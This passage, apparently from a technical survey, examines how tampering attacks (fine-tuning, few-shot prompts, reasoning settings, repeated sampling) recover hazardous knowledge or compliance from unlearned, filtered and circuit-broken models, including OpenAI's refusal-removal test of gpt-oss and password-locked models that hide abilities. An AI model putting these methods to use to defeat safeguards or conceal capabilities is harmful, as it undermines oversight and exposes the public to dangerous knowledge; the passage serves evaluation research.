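O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered and circuit-broken models with a longer few-shot prompt containing 16 held-out questions and answers about hazardous biology. They ran the test three times. The filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered baseline but higher than the circuit-broken models. Models with both defences resisted the examples better than models with filtering alone.

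The examples may have helped the filtered models by supplying a few related facts or by showing them what correct options on this test tend to look like. They probably didn't help mainly by teaching the format, since extra multiple-choice training had barely raised the models' scores. Filtering was especially robust to prompt-based attacks under cloze scoring, which fits the idea that the models were using clues in the visible options. Off-topic examples would have helped test this, because they cannot reveal patterns specific to the hazardous questions.

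Circuit breaking should also disrupt the model's processing of the few-shot examples, because they are hazardous text. A circuit-broken model may therefore fail to use information in the examples that a filtered model can process normally. A separate test by O'Brien and colleagues shows this difference directly.

#### When the prompt contains the answer

For that test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who could read the abstract. The models saw only the question and its options in the closed-book version, and also saw the abstract in the open-book version.

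The filtered models did well on the open-book version, in which the prompt contains the answer, but adding circuit breaking made them much worse at it. The open-book score measures how well a model uses supplied text, so the gap between the two versions doesn't measure recovered knowledge. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar test, in-context relearning, in which the researcher adds background on the forgotten topic to the prompt. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the model has the information only while it is in the prompt.

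An open-book test can still help to diagnose a defence, because a closed-book score alone cannot show whether the model lacks a fact or the defence is interfering with how it processes the topic. A model that merely lacks a fact should be able to find it in the supplied text, so a low open-book score suggests interference.

Whether the open-book score matters for risk depends on what the attacker can find. If the relevant papers are public, an attacker can paste them into the prompt, so keeping their contents out of the model's weights offers limited protection. But O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with a search tool could also read the papers directly, so the model may add little.

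#### Compliance

Few-shot prompts can also raise scores on compliance tests by showing a model agreeing to harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tried this on two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from earlier research, one of which had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was substantially more vulnerable to the examples than the unfiltered one, but circuit breaking protected both.

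This is the opposite of the result for hazardous biology, where filtering helped. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works when an answer requires precise knowledge that is missing from the training data. Agreeing to a harmful request is mostly a matter of behaviour, which a few examples can demonstrate. The models were small, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

### Examples after an attack on the weights

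Very few published results show how solved examples affect a hazard score after fine-tuning. The closest is an open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues, which put an abstract in the prompt and was repeated after the models were fine-tuned on hazardous papers. No defence, including filtering with circuit breaking, resisted fine-tuning and the abstract together. Fine-tuning must have restored the circuit-broken models' ability to use hazardous text in the prompt. The open-book score does not show how many facts fine-tuning restored to the weights, because the abstract supplied them.

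After Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned their models on ordinary web text, zero-shot scores returned to about the original level. The Llama model with RMU, for instance, reached 72.0% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 71.0% before unlearning. Without fine-tuning, the same model scored only 21.3% with the best of roughly 40 prompts. A model may therefore retain nearly all of the knowledge even when rewording and examples don't bring it out.

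*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) reached a similar conclusion with models that researchers had trained to use an ability only when the prompt contained a password. The researchers therefore knew that the ability was still there without the password. Finding another prompt that unlocked it was very hard, but fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored it, even when the demonstrations came from a restricted domain.

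#### Comparing the gains

A researcher can learn more about what an attack did by scoring the model with and without examples, both before and after the attack. The examples should be off-topic and the same each time. The scores in this table are invented.

| Effect of the attack | Zero-shot before | Few-shot before | Zero-shot after | Few-shot after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It taught only the answer format | 14 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
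| It restored knowledge | 14 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| It restored knowledge but disrupted the format | 14 | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| It brought out what examples already could | 14 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

In the top row, the attack raises the zero-shot score by 16 points but doesn't change the few-shot score. The examples already gave the model the answer format, so learning it again added no correct answers. In the second row, the few-shot score rises by 30 points, which a better format cannot explain. The third row could occur after fine-tuning on scientific papers, if the model has the relevant knowledge but now tends to write prose, and a zero-shot test would miss most of that recovery.

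The bottom row has the same zero-shot scores as the second row, but its few-shot score is the same before and after the attack. In that case, the attack removes the need for examples but gives nothing new to an attacker who already uses them. Reporting only the zero-shot scores would make it look as if the defence had hidden the knowledge, even though five solved questions in the prompt could bring it out.

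This comparison cannot show whether restored knowledge was already in the weights or came from the attacker's training texts. It also cannot rule out that the attack taught the model to exploit clues in the options. Answering those questions requires controlling the attack data, as Hu and colleagues did in their experiment, and testing the model with the options hidden.

One fine-tuning experiment suggests that practice with the format does not fully explain recovery. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) divided WMDP into two groups, attacked several unlearned models with material from one group, as either multiple-choice questions or plain text, and then tested them on the other group. An RMU model reached 45% after training on questions and 48% or 51% after training on text, depending on the group. Plain text gave the higher score in all eight comparisons with two groups.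 If the attacks had mainly taught the format, the questions should have worked better. However, the two kinds of attack ran for different numbers of passes, so the comparison is not exact.

#### When examples lower the score

Fine-tuning can also leave a model unable to use examples properly. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a defence called CTRL and tested its general knowledge with few-shot prompts. Accuracy fell from about 40% to 8% because the model kept repeating the answer to one of the examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture of data produced the same copying. Without the examples, the CTRL model still scored 8%, and many of its replies were wrong or garbled.

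The same problem could lower the few-shot score in a hazard test after an attack, making it look as if the model had resisted the attack. Checking whether the replies repeat an example would reveal the problem. The answer letters in the examples also need to be balanced. In Doshi and Stickland's sample prompt, three of the five answers are A and none is B, so a model that copied the pattern would favour some options regardless of the question. Shuffling the examples and their options would show how much of the score depends on that pattern.

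## Does reasoning before answering raise the score?

Reasoning before answering can raise or lower a hazard score, and there is little direct evidence about which happens after tampering. Most studies that vary the reasoning use unlearned models that nobody has attacked, and some of those models reveal more when they answer without reasoning. OpenAI's worst-case test of its open-weight model gpt-oss involved tampering, but it used the highest reasoning setting throughout, so it has no results at lower settings to compare.

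### What reasoning changes

A model that answers immediately has only the question to work from. With chain-of-thought, it first writes some reasoning *r*, then chooses an answer *a* based on both the question *q* and what it has written:

P(*a* | *q*) = Σ<sub>*r*</sub> P(*r* | *q*) × P(*a* | *q*, *r*)

The sum runs over every piece of reasoning the model might write, but a single run produces only one. The score therefore depends on both what the model knows and whether it tends to write useful reasoning. Ordinary chat models reason in writing when a prompt asks them to or shows worked examples. Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, do so by default and keep the reasoning separate from the final reply.

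Reasoning before answering should help most when a question has several steps. The question "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" needs one fact, and a model that hasn't learned it is unlikely to produce it by reasoning first. "How many Earth days does the planet closest to the Sun take to complete three orbits?" requires the model to identify Mercury, recall that its year lasts 88 days, and multiply by three to get 264. A model might have learned both facts and still fail if it has to answer immediately.

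Many hazard questions depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) note in *Reasoning Model Unlearning* that biology answers often need little reasoning. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) observe in the gpt-oss study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, that many harmful capabilities come from combining knowledge of the world. Reasoning may therefore raise scores little on WMDP's biology questions and more on tests of troubleshooting or hacking.

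Multi-step questions can also reach knowledge that direct questions miss. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books into questions with six logical structures. One unlearning method left Llama-3.1-8B with 41% of its original accuracy on direct questions, but 72% on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence. But when the same model was unlearned with RMU instead, it kept 78% of its accuracy on direct questions and only 12% on questions that combined several conditions. These comparisons change the question, not whether the model reasons in writing, so they show only where reasoning might matter.

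### How reasoning can lower a score

The simplest problem is a token limit. Suppose a model would get 60% of questions right if it could always finish, but the limit cuts off 20% of its answers. If the harness marks those answers wrong and those questions are as hard for the model as the rest, the score is 0.8 × 60%, or 48%.

That error also affects measured recovery. If the undefended model scores 70% and the defended one 25%, with no answers cut off for either, the attacked model's recovery is 0.78 at its true score of 60% but 0.51 at its measured score of 48%. An attack that only shortened the model's answers, so that none were cut off, would raise the measured score from 48% to 60%.

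Dividing the 48% score by the 80% of answers that finished gives 60%, which is right only if the unfinished questions were no harder than the rest. They probably were harder, since difficult questions tend to need more reasoning. Without an assumption about their difficulty, the true score could be anywhere from 48%, if the model would have got them all wrong, to 68%, if it would have got them all right. Rerunning the unfinished questions with a higher token limit is better than estimating the score.

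Reasoning may also lead a model not to answer. Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, trained models to produce reasoning that starts sensibly, grows uncertain and ends without an answer. A low score from such a model shows that the safeguard works while the model reasons, but an attacker can delete or replace the reasoning.

Unlearning can also stop a model from finishing its reasoning. Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, tested models unlearned with R²MU, a version of RMU that disturbs activations on the model's reasoning as well as on the text it should forget. On 95% to 100% of prompts about the fictional authors they were meant to forget, the models never properly ended their reasoning, so they gave no final answer. A harness that looked only for correct answers would record almost perfect forgetting. Raising the token limit would not help a model stuck in a loop, but the harness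 could insert the end-of-reasoning marker and let the model answer from there.

### The collapse of written reasoning in TAR models

The two TAR-Bio models show how much a defence can damage reasoning on unrelated subjects. The table gives their scores, in per cent, on several general benchmarks that Qi and colleagues ran before any fine-tuning attack.

| Test | Undefended model | TAR-Bio-v1 | TAR-Bio-v2 |
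|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 20.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, letter scoring) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |

The models did far worse on tests that required written solutions than on MMLU, which is scored on the answer letter. On GSM8K, Qi and colleagues showed each model five worked examples and looked for the final answer after a fixed marker. A model that reasoned correctly but left out the marker would have failed the question, so formatting could account for part of the drop, but they also found that many outputs were nonsense.

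The prompt is unlikely to explain the collapse. Qi and colleagues tried each test with and without the start token and reported the better result. They also used the chat template for MATH but not for GSM8K, and scores collapsed on both. Version 1 could still write usable answers to multiple-choice biology questions, where it scored over 45%, so the damage seems to have been worse for longer solutions.

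A low chain-of-thought score on WMDP would therefore be weak evidence about what either TAR model knows. Evaluators should also give both models a harmless reasoning test with the same settings. If the models fail that too, letter scoring or a prefilled answer is a better way to look for remaining knowledge.

Fine-tuning might repair this kind of damage, which would complicate any comparison before and after an attack. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a version of Zephyr-7B whose general abilities had been damaged by unlearning. Fine-tuning it to restore the forgotten material also raised its general accuracy from 26.3% to 54.5%, so part of the apparent recovery was general repair. Three similarly damaged versions of Llama-3.1-8B did not recover under the attack. Running GSM8K on a TAR model after each attack would show whether its reasoning had generally recovered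 when its hazard score rose.

### Answers that appear only in the reasoning

Unlearning can remove an answer from the final reply but leave it in the reasoning. Wang, Fan and colleagues tested two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for this on WMDP. OpenAI's o3-mini judged whether each piece of reasoning contained a leak. Leaks included adding relevant knowledge, correctly ruling out an option and supporting the right answer. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, in per cent. The reasoning column averages two maths tests and a science test.

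| Version | Reasoning that leaks | Correct final answers | Reasoning tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.5 | 61.8 | 52.7 | 53.0 |
| RMU | 19.7 | 30.7 | 49.5 | 46.0 |
| RMU with an empty reasoning section | 18.9 | 30.8 | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| R²MU without protection for reasoning | 1.0 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
| R²MU | 1.0 | 30.9 | 52.6 | 46.4 |

RMU brought the final answers close to chance, but almost a fifth of the reasoning still leaked. The share was 31.2% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Some of this could be luck, because a model that picked one of four options at random and argued for it would support the correct one a quarter of the time, and ruling out a wrong option by chance is even more likely. Counting how often the reasoning supported each wrong option would provide the missing baseline.

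The fourth row shows the TAR pattern again in a reasoning model. Without training to protect its reasoning, the R²MU model scored zero on all three reasoning tests. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, was about the same as RMU's, so that test alone would not have revealed the damage.

The full R²MU model's good results on the maths and science tests need not conflict with the endless reasoning that Maccoby and Wang observed, because they used prompts about forgotten material and those tests did not. But a model that rarely finished could not get 30.9% of WMDP right from written answers if the harness marked unfinished ones wrong. The WMDP models may have finished more often, or the scoring may not have required a finished reply.

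#### Skipping the reasoning

In the third row, Wang, Fan and colleagues gave the model an empty reasoning section to make it answer at once. Accuracy barely changed, at 30.8% compared with 30.7%, but the model often reasoned anyway, so the result does not show how accurate it would be without reasoning.

Yoon and colleagues found clearer differences. They taught a reasoning model about 200 fictional authors, made it unlearn 1% of the material, and compared three settings: normal reasoning, an empty reasoning section, and a short statement that the model could answer without much thought. They scored each final reply by how much of the correct answer's wording it contained. One unlearning method trained the model to write "I don't know" as both its reasoning and its answer. After four passes through the data, this method appeared to have removed the information completely when the model reasoned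 normally, but the scores were still high when the reasoning was skipped or shortened.

The model may have learned to give up during its reasoning, so that removing the reasoning also removed the cue for giving up. The opposite failure occurred when Yoon and colleagues trained only the final answer to be "I don't know". On a scale where 1 means complete forgetting, that model scored 0.92 for its answers and 0.08 for its reasoning. A test that uses only one reasoning setting and checks only the final reply could miss both problems.

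Yoon and colleagues did not attack these models afterwards, and Wang, Fan and colleagues did not test resistance to later fine-tuning. The results are a good reason to vary the reasoning on tampered models, but they do not show which setting would give the highest score.

#### Does leaked text prove that the knowledge is still there?

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) argue in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* that reasoning before answering does not raise the score. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to memorise a distinctive phrase about each of 60 fictional authors and to restate the author's biography in its reasoning. They then applied unlearning only to the final answers. When they supplied the first six tokens of each phrase, the model completed it in 60% of final answers and 83% of reasoning traces.

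That gap could mean that the weights had kept the phrases, or that the model was repeating a behavior that unlearning had not changed. Replacing the reasoning with a short neutral sentence lowered the success rate of the final answers from 60% to 37%, and leaving the reasoning empty lowered it to 20%. In a second run with a different random seed, the same replacements raised the rate to between 98% and 100%. With only 60 phrases and two runs, the experiment is too small to establish a typical effect, but it shows that skipping the reasoning can sharply lower or raise the score.

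The software that separates reasoning from answers can also cause errors. In another model, at least 60% of replies lacked the marker that closes the reasoning. The software treated the reasoning in those replies as empty and reported a leak rate of 8%, although the final answers contained the memorised phrase every time. Li, Fan and Zhuang recommend swapping the reasoning text as an easy check and measuring the probability of the phrase directly.

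Leaked text matters for hazard even if its origin is unclear. Anyone running an open-weight model can read everything it writes, so a dangerous fact in the reasoning is as available as one in the final reply. Leakage may be worse in models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. *LEMUR* (2026) reports that image-and-text models trained this way leaked much more private information in their reasoning than the models they were built from.

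### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI estimated what a capable attacker could get out of gpt-oss-120b before the company released it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They tampered with the model using reinforcement learning:

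- **Refusals.** They rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while performance on general benchmarks held up.
- **Biology.** They trained the model to mix reasoning with web searches, using specialist biology data and examples that rewarded compliance.
- **Cybersecurity.** They trained it on 264 hacking challenges in an environment with a command line and a web browser, and blocked sites that contained solutions.

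They used the model's highest reasoning setting in both training and testing. The biology training data included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so a WMDP score for the tampered model would partly measure memorisation. They used other tests instead, including free-response questions, questions about practical laboratory knowledge and exercises in finding mistakes in protocols.

The free-response test showed the largest change. The released model scored zero because it refused, while the tampered model exceeded the expert baseline of 20%. The tampered model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols. OpenAI rated o3, its closed model, below its "High" risk threshold. The tampered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. On four external tests, it performed about as well as o3 on average.

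The cybersecurity training added little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless it received hints. Many failures came from poor time management and trouble with tools. The model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and adding the browser, so their study gives little evidence that reasoning caused the increase. They also took the most common answer from several independent attempts at two of the biology tests, but this did not improve the results.

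The browser also changes what the score measures. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data, and Casper and colleagues cite the model as a case where filtering was ineffective. The evidence is that, after similar training to remove refusals, it did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model whose biology data had not been cut back in the same way. But a model with a browser can look up facts that are missing from its weights. Evaluators therefore need to run the test without the browser to measure recovered knowledge, and with it to estimate what an attacker could achieve.

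### When to include reasoning, and with what budget

A worst-case test should include reasoning whenever the tampered model can still reason coherently and the task has more than one step. For a reasoning model, it should also include runs with the reasoning skipped and shortened, because an attacker can use whichever setting works best. *STaR* (2026) builds this into its score for unlearning:

score = 1 − max<sub>*d*</sub> leakage(*d*)

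Here *d* is the reasoning setting, and leakage is the similarity between the model's output and the information it should withhold. High leakage in one setting is enough to lower the score, so a developer cannot hide it by averaging across settings. A researcher can apply the same rule to a hazard test by reporting the highest accuracy among the settings.

The reasoning budget should be large enough that raising it further no longer changes the score. In the earlier example, raising the share of finished answers from 80% to 98% would lift the score from 48% to nearly 59%, with no change in the model. A label such as "high effort" is not enough to reproduce a result, because it does not say how much text the model could write. A usable report states:

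- the reasoning setting and any text the researcher put in the reasoning section
- the maximum number of tokens for the reasoning and for the final answer, or for both together
- the share of replies that did not finish, and how the harness scored them
- any tools the model could use, and the limits on using them
- the number of attempts at each question and how the researcher combined them
- whether the score counts hazardous information in the reasoning or only in the final reply

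## How do temperature and repeated sampling change the result?

Repeated sampling can greatly raise the chance that a model gives at least one harmful answer, even when its average score hardly changes. The most detailed evidence comes from *Leak@k*, which sampled replies from unlearned models and estimated how much they would reveal in up to 128 attempts at each question. One model revealed information it should have forgotten in 21% of single replies, but at least once in 128 replies for 75% of the questions. However, a model that had never seen the information gave the right answer at least once for 62% of the questions, so much of the rise comes from lucky guesses.

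### How temperature works

To sample text, the harness divides every logit by the temperature *T* before it turns the logits into probabilities:

P<sub>*T*</sub>(*t*) = exp(*z<sub>t</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*v*</sub> exp(*z<sub>v</sub>*/*T*)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Higher temperatures make improbable tokens more likely, and as the temperature approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

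Suppose a model can begin its reply with only two tokens: "Sorry", which always leads to a refusal, and "Sure", which always leads to a harmful answer. The logit of "Sorry" is higher by 2. Greedy decoding picks "Sorry" every time, so the model never complies. At temperature 1, the probability of "Sure" is 1/(1 + e²), or 11.9%, and the chance that at least one of 20 independent samples complies is 1 − (1 − 0.119)<sup>20</sup>, or 92%.

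| Temperature | One sample complies | At least one of 20 complies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 5.4% | 67% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 92% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 99.8% |

The effect reverses if an attack puts "Sure" ahead by 2 logits. The model then complies every time under greedy decoding, but only 88% of the time with one sample at temperature 1. A higher temperature should therefore raise the average harm score of a model that mostly refuses, and may lower the score of a model whose refusals an attack has removed.

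Temperature has no effect on letter scoring. Dividing all the logits by the same number leaves A, B, C and D in the same order, so the harness records the same answer.

Many harnesses also use top-p, which limits sampling to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. In the example, "Sorry" has a probability of 88% at temperature 1. With top-p at 0.8, it is the only token in the group, so the model never complies, however many samples the researcher draws. A report that gives only the temperature therefore omits a setting that can determine the result.

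### Three ways to combine the samples

A researcher who has drawn several replies to each question can combine them in three ways:

- **The mean** is the share of all replies that succeed. It estimates how often a single attempt works.
- **Success in *k***, often written pass@*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* replies succeeds.
- **Majority vote** takes the most common answer and scores only that one.

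At temperature 1, the model in the example gives a harmful answer in 12% of samples on average, and the chance of at least one harmful answer in 20 samples is 92%. Its score under majority vote is almost zero because refusals nearly always outnumber harmful answers.

The usual way to estimate success in *k* is to draw *n* replies, with *n* larger than *k*, and count the *c* that succeed. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) gives the standard unbiased estimator for one question, which the researcher then averages over all the questions:

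success in *k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* replies from *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. If 2 of 10 replies succeed, the estimate for three attempts is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, which uses the observed success rate of 20%, gives 49% and is too low on average. When *k* is 1, the estimator equals the mean success rate.

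Success in *k* is a poor measure of how reliable a model is. *LUMOS* (2026) points out that the metric doesn't account for how the model spreads probability over its replies. When *k* is 100, a model that is right 5% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time both score above 99%.

### Leakage from unlearned models

#### The metric

*Leak@k* extends success in *k* to graded scores. Each reply gets a score *S* from 0 to 1 for how much of the forgotten answer it reveals, and the metric is the expected score of the most revealing reply:

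leak@*k* = E[max(*S*<sub>1</sub>, …, *S<sub>k</sub>*)]

The study drew 200 replies per question and, in effect, averaged the highest score over every possible set of *k* replies. If every score is 0 or 1, this is the same as success in *k*. Drawing only *k* replies and keeping the highest score also gives the right answer on average, but with more noise. In 25 repetitions of one evaluation, the study's estimate had a standard deviation of at most 0.7 points.

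The study covered three benchmarks:

- **TOFU** has questions about 200 fictional authors. The models had to forget 20 of them, which gave 400 test questions.
- **MUSE-News** has 100 questions about BBC news articles.
- **WMDP** supplied its biology questions.

The unlearning methods included RMU, NPO, several variants of NPO, and GradDiff, which raises the model's loss on the material to forget while training it to keep predicting other text well.

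#### Greedy decoding against 128 attempts

The table shows TOFU results, in per cent, for a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama. A classifier judged whether each reply contained the correct answer. The sampled results use a temperature of 1 and no top-p limit. The retrained model learned from the same data as the original, except for the 20 authors.

| Model | Greedy | One sample | Best of 8 | Best of 128 |
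|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.3 | 28.8 | 63.5 | 88.6 |
| Retrained without the data | 8.3 | 16.9 | 38.0 | 62.2 |
| GradDiff | 29.5 | 26.1 | 57.0 | 83.5 |
| NPO | 19.0 | 20.6 | 47.6 | 74.5 |
| NPO with an entropy penalty | 25.2 | 24.6 | 51.4 | 76.4 |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5 | 10.9 | 30.7 | 55.2 |

Greedy decoding and single samples gave similar average leak rates for the unlearned models, but the leaks were not always on the same questions. With greedy decoding, the NPO model leaked the answers to 19% of the questions. With sampling, it leaked the answers to those questions only 62% of the time, but it also leaked the answers to the other questions 11% of the time, so the average barely changed.

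The mean also does not determine success in *k*. If the NPO model had leaked every answer with the same 20.6% probability, at least one of eight replies would have leaked the answer for 84% of the questions. The measured figure was 47.6%, because the model leaked some answers often and others hardly ever.

The retrained model was never trained on those authors, so it leaked nothing in the ordinary sense, yet it answered 62.2% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 attempts. BLUR-NPO scored lower, at 55.2%, so its score is no evidence that the knowledge survived, although *Leak@k* counts it as leakage.

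A fairer comparison scores each unlearned model on a scale where the retrained model is 0 and the original is 1. NPO scores 0.41 with greedy decoding, 0.31 with one sample and 0.47 with the best of 128 samples. On this scale, greedy decoding revealed most of what repeated sampling found.

The study also introduced an unlearning method that trains a model on its own replies that leaked information. With 128 attempts, a model trained with one version of the method scored 4.1%, far below the retrained model. It therefore seems to have learned to avoid the right answers rather than forgotten them. Fine-tuning might undo that avoidance, but the study did not attack any model's weights after unlearning.

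#### Why sampling finds hidden answers

Once a model samples an improbable first token, the rest of the answer can become much more likely. In the study's MUSE-News replies that revealed the price of a driving test, the first digit had an average probability of only 18%, but the last digits reached 86%. Greedy decoding would have missed the price if any other token was more probable than the correct first digit.

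Top-p mattered more than temperature on all three benchmarks. On TOFU, with a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.2, leakage stayed almost flat as the number of attempts (*k*) grew, because whenever the most likely token had a probability of at least 20%, it was the only one that could be sampled. With a temperature of 0.2 and a top-p of 1, more attempts revealed more answers.

On WMDP, RMU's score rose with more samples, both on multiple choice and when the model wrote free-form answers without seeing the options. NPO's multiple-choice score stayed at 26% regardless of the number of samples, and its free-form score was zero because the answers were gibberish. More sampling cannot help much when a safeguard has damaged the model's ability to write.

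#### How many samples rule out a leak?

A few samples without a leak are weak evidence that a model won't leak. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) proposes reporting an upper limit on the chance that the next reply leaks. If none of *n* independent samples leaks, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is 14% after 20 samples and 0.3% after 1,024, the number drawn per question in some of the paper's tests.

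For a Llama 2 model trained to unlearn Harry Potter, greedy decoding suggested that the unlearning had worked, but the upper limit on the leak rate was above 10% for 38% of the questions. A high limit can reflect either real leaks or too few samples, so it is more informative when reported with the observed leak rate.

### Temperature and seeds after fine-tuning

Fraser and colleagues tested refusal after tampering, which the unlearning studies did not do for unlearning. The tampering was harmless fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, using 14,624 examples from each. For each combination of model and dataset, they used five random seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data, which produced 100 checkpoints. Training Llama on its own answers added another 50.

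One study tested Llama and Mistral models on 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The higher temperature raised the average compliance of every fine-tuned Llama configuration but had no discernible effect on Mistral. For Llama, the ranges across seeds at the two temperatures overlapped so much that a researcher with only one trained model could have reached the opposite conclusion. The sampled runs also excluded tokens less than a tenth as probable as the most likely one, which may have limited the effect of temperature.

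The training seed sometimes mattered more. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on Dolly for four passes scored from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed. With 440 requests, random sampling of replies would give each score a standard deviation of at most about 0.02, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Drawing more replies from one checkpoint would not reveal this variation, because it comes from training.

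Fraser and colleagues also ran the same test five times on individual models at temperature 0.7. Scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned Llama model criticised the user for requesting a racist message, then wrote one when given the same prompt again. One defence could therefore appear better than another only because of chance variation between runs.

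### How often one sample misleads

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a single reply is unrepresentative, using four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters that nobody had tampered with. Each model answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the 20 replies did not all get the same label.

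For Llama 3.1 8B, one reply disagreed with the majority label on about 7.5% of prompts. The rate was 1.3% under greedy decoding and 9.7% at temperature 1. With all temperatures pooled, three replies reduced it to about 5% and ten to about 2%. These rates slightly underestimate error, because the replies being checked also helped determine the majority.

The majority label, the most common one across repeated samples, describes typical behaviour but can hide a serious failure. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partly helpful replies and three fully compliant ones. The majority label was refusal, but a user who tried a few times would probably have got the passage. An estimate of what an attacker could obtain should count the three successes.

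Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1 (3.0%), which Larsen suggests may be due to less coherent replies. Models complied at least once in 13% of the combinations of prompt and model, and in those cases the median expected number of attempts before a model complied was 2. Copyright requests were far less stable than most others, so these figures may not apply to requests about weapons.

#### Greedy decoding can vary too

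Greedy decoding can give different text on repeated runs, although in theory it should not. In Larsen's tests, all five greedy replies were identical for 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. Tiny rounding differences on the graphics processors probably cause this, since they can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks first.

The judge also added noise. For 9 of the 154 Qwen prompts where all five greedy replies were identical, it did not give all five the same label. It ran at its default temperature of 1, so researchers who want repeatable scores should control the judge's temperature as well as the tested model's.

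### When are many samples a fair test?

Drawing many samples is a fair test when the attacker can recognise a good answer. Anyone can tell a refusal from a detailed reply, and a hacker can run code to see whether it works. Someone with the weights also faces no usage limits and can generate replies cheaply. Generating 200 replies to each of the 400 TOFU questions took researchers about ten minutes. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) warns that one to three samples per prompt can miss failures. If a model complies 1% of the time, three samples have a 97% chance of missing it, but an attacker can easily draw hundreds.

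Success in *k* counts a question as solved if any of *k* tries is correct, which overstates the hazard when only the researcher has the answer key. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random is right at least once in four tries 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68), and at least once in 16 tries 99% of the time. An attacker without the key learns nothing from these guesses because they can't tell which one is right.

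Majority vote is a better way to use repeated samples on multiple-choice questions, because an attacker can apply it without knowing the answer. It is most useful when the model reasons before answering, since its reasoning may lead to different answers in different samples. Voting raises accuracy on a question when the right answer is the most common one and lowers it when a wrong answer is more common. If a model picks the right option 30% of the time and one wrong option 40% of the time, its mean accuracy is 30%, but its majority vote will usually be wrong.

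Free-form biology answers fall between these cases. An expert may be able to spot the one good answer among 128, while a novice may not. To simulate the novice, a researcher can have a second language model choose one reply without seeing the answer key, then grade only that reply. The score would then depend on both the chance of producing a good answer and the difficulty of finding it.

#### Judge errors and recovery

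Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless replies as harmful, a request that gets 100 harmless replies will still count as a success 87% of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* sampled 100 replies to each of 50 harmful requests at temperature 0.8. The share of requests with at least one success was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judging method. Checking the successful replies by hand would show how many were actually harmful.

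The number of samples can change measured recovery while the models stay the same. Suppose each sample succeeds 50% of the time for the undefended model, 5% for the defended one and 20% after an attack, with the same rates on every question. Recovery calculated from these mean success rates is (20 − 5)/(50 − 5), or 0.33. If a question instead counts as solved when at least one of 20 samples succeeds, the three scores are 100%, 64% and 99%, and recovery is 0.97. The defended model's 64% is the more important result, because it means an attacker who samples repeatedly could often succeed without tampering.

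### Decoding in the RepNoise tests

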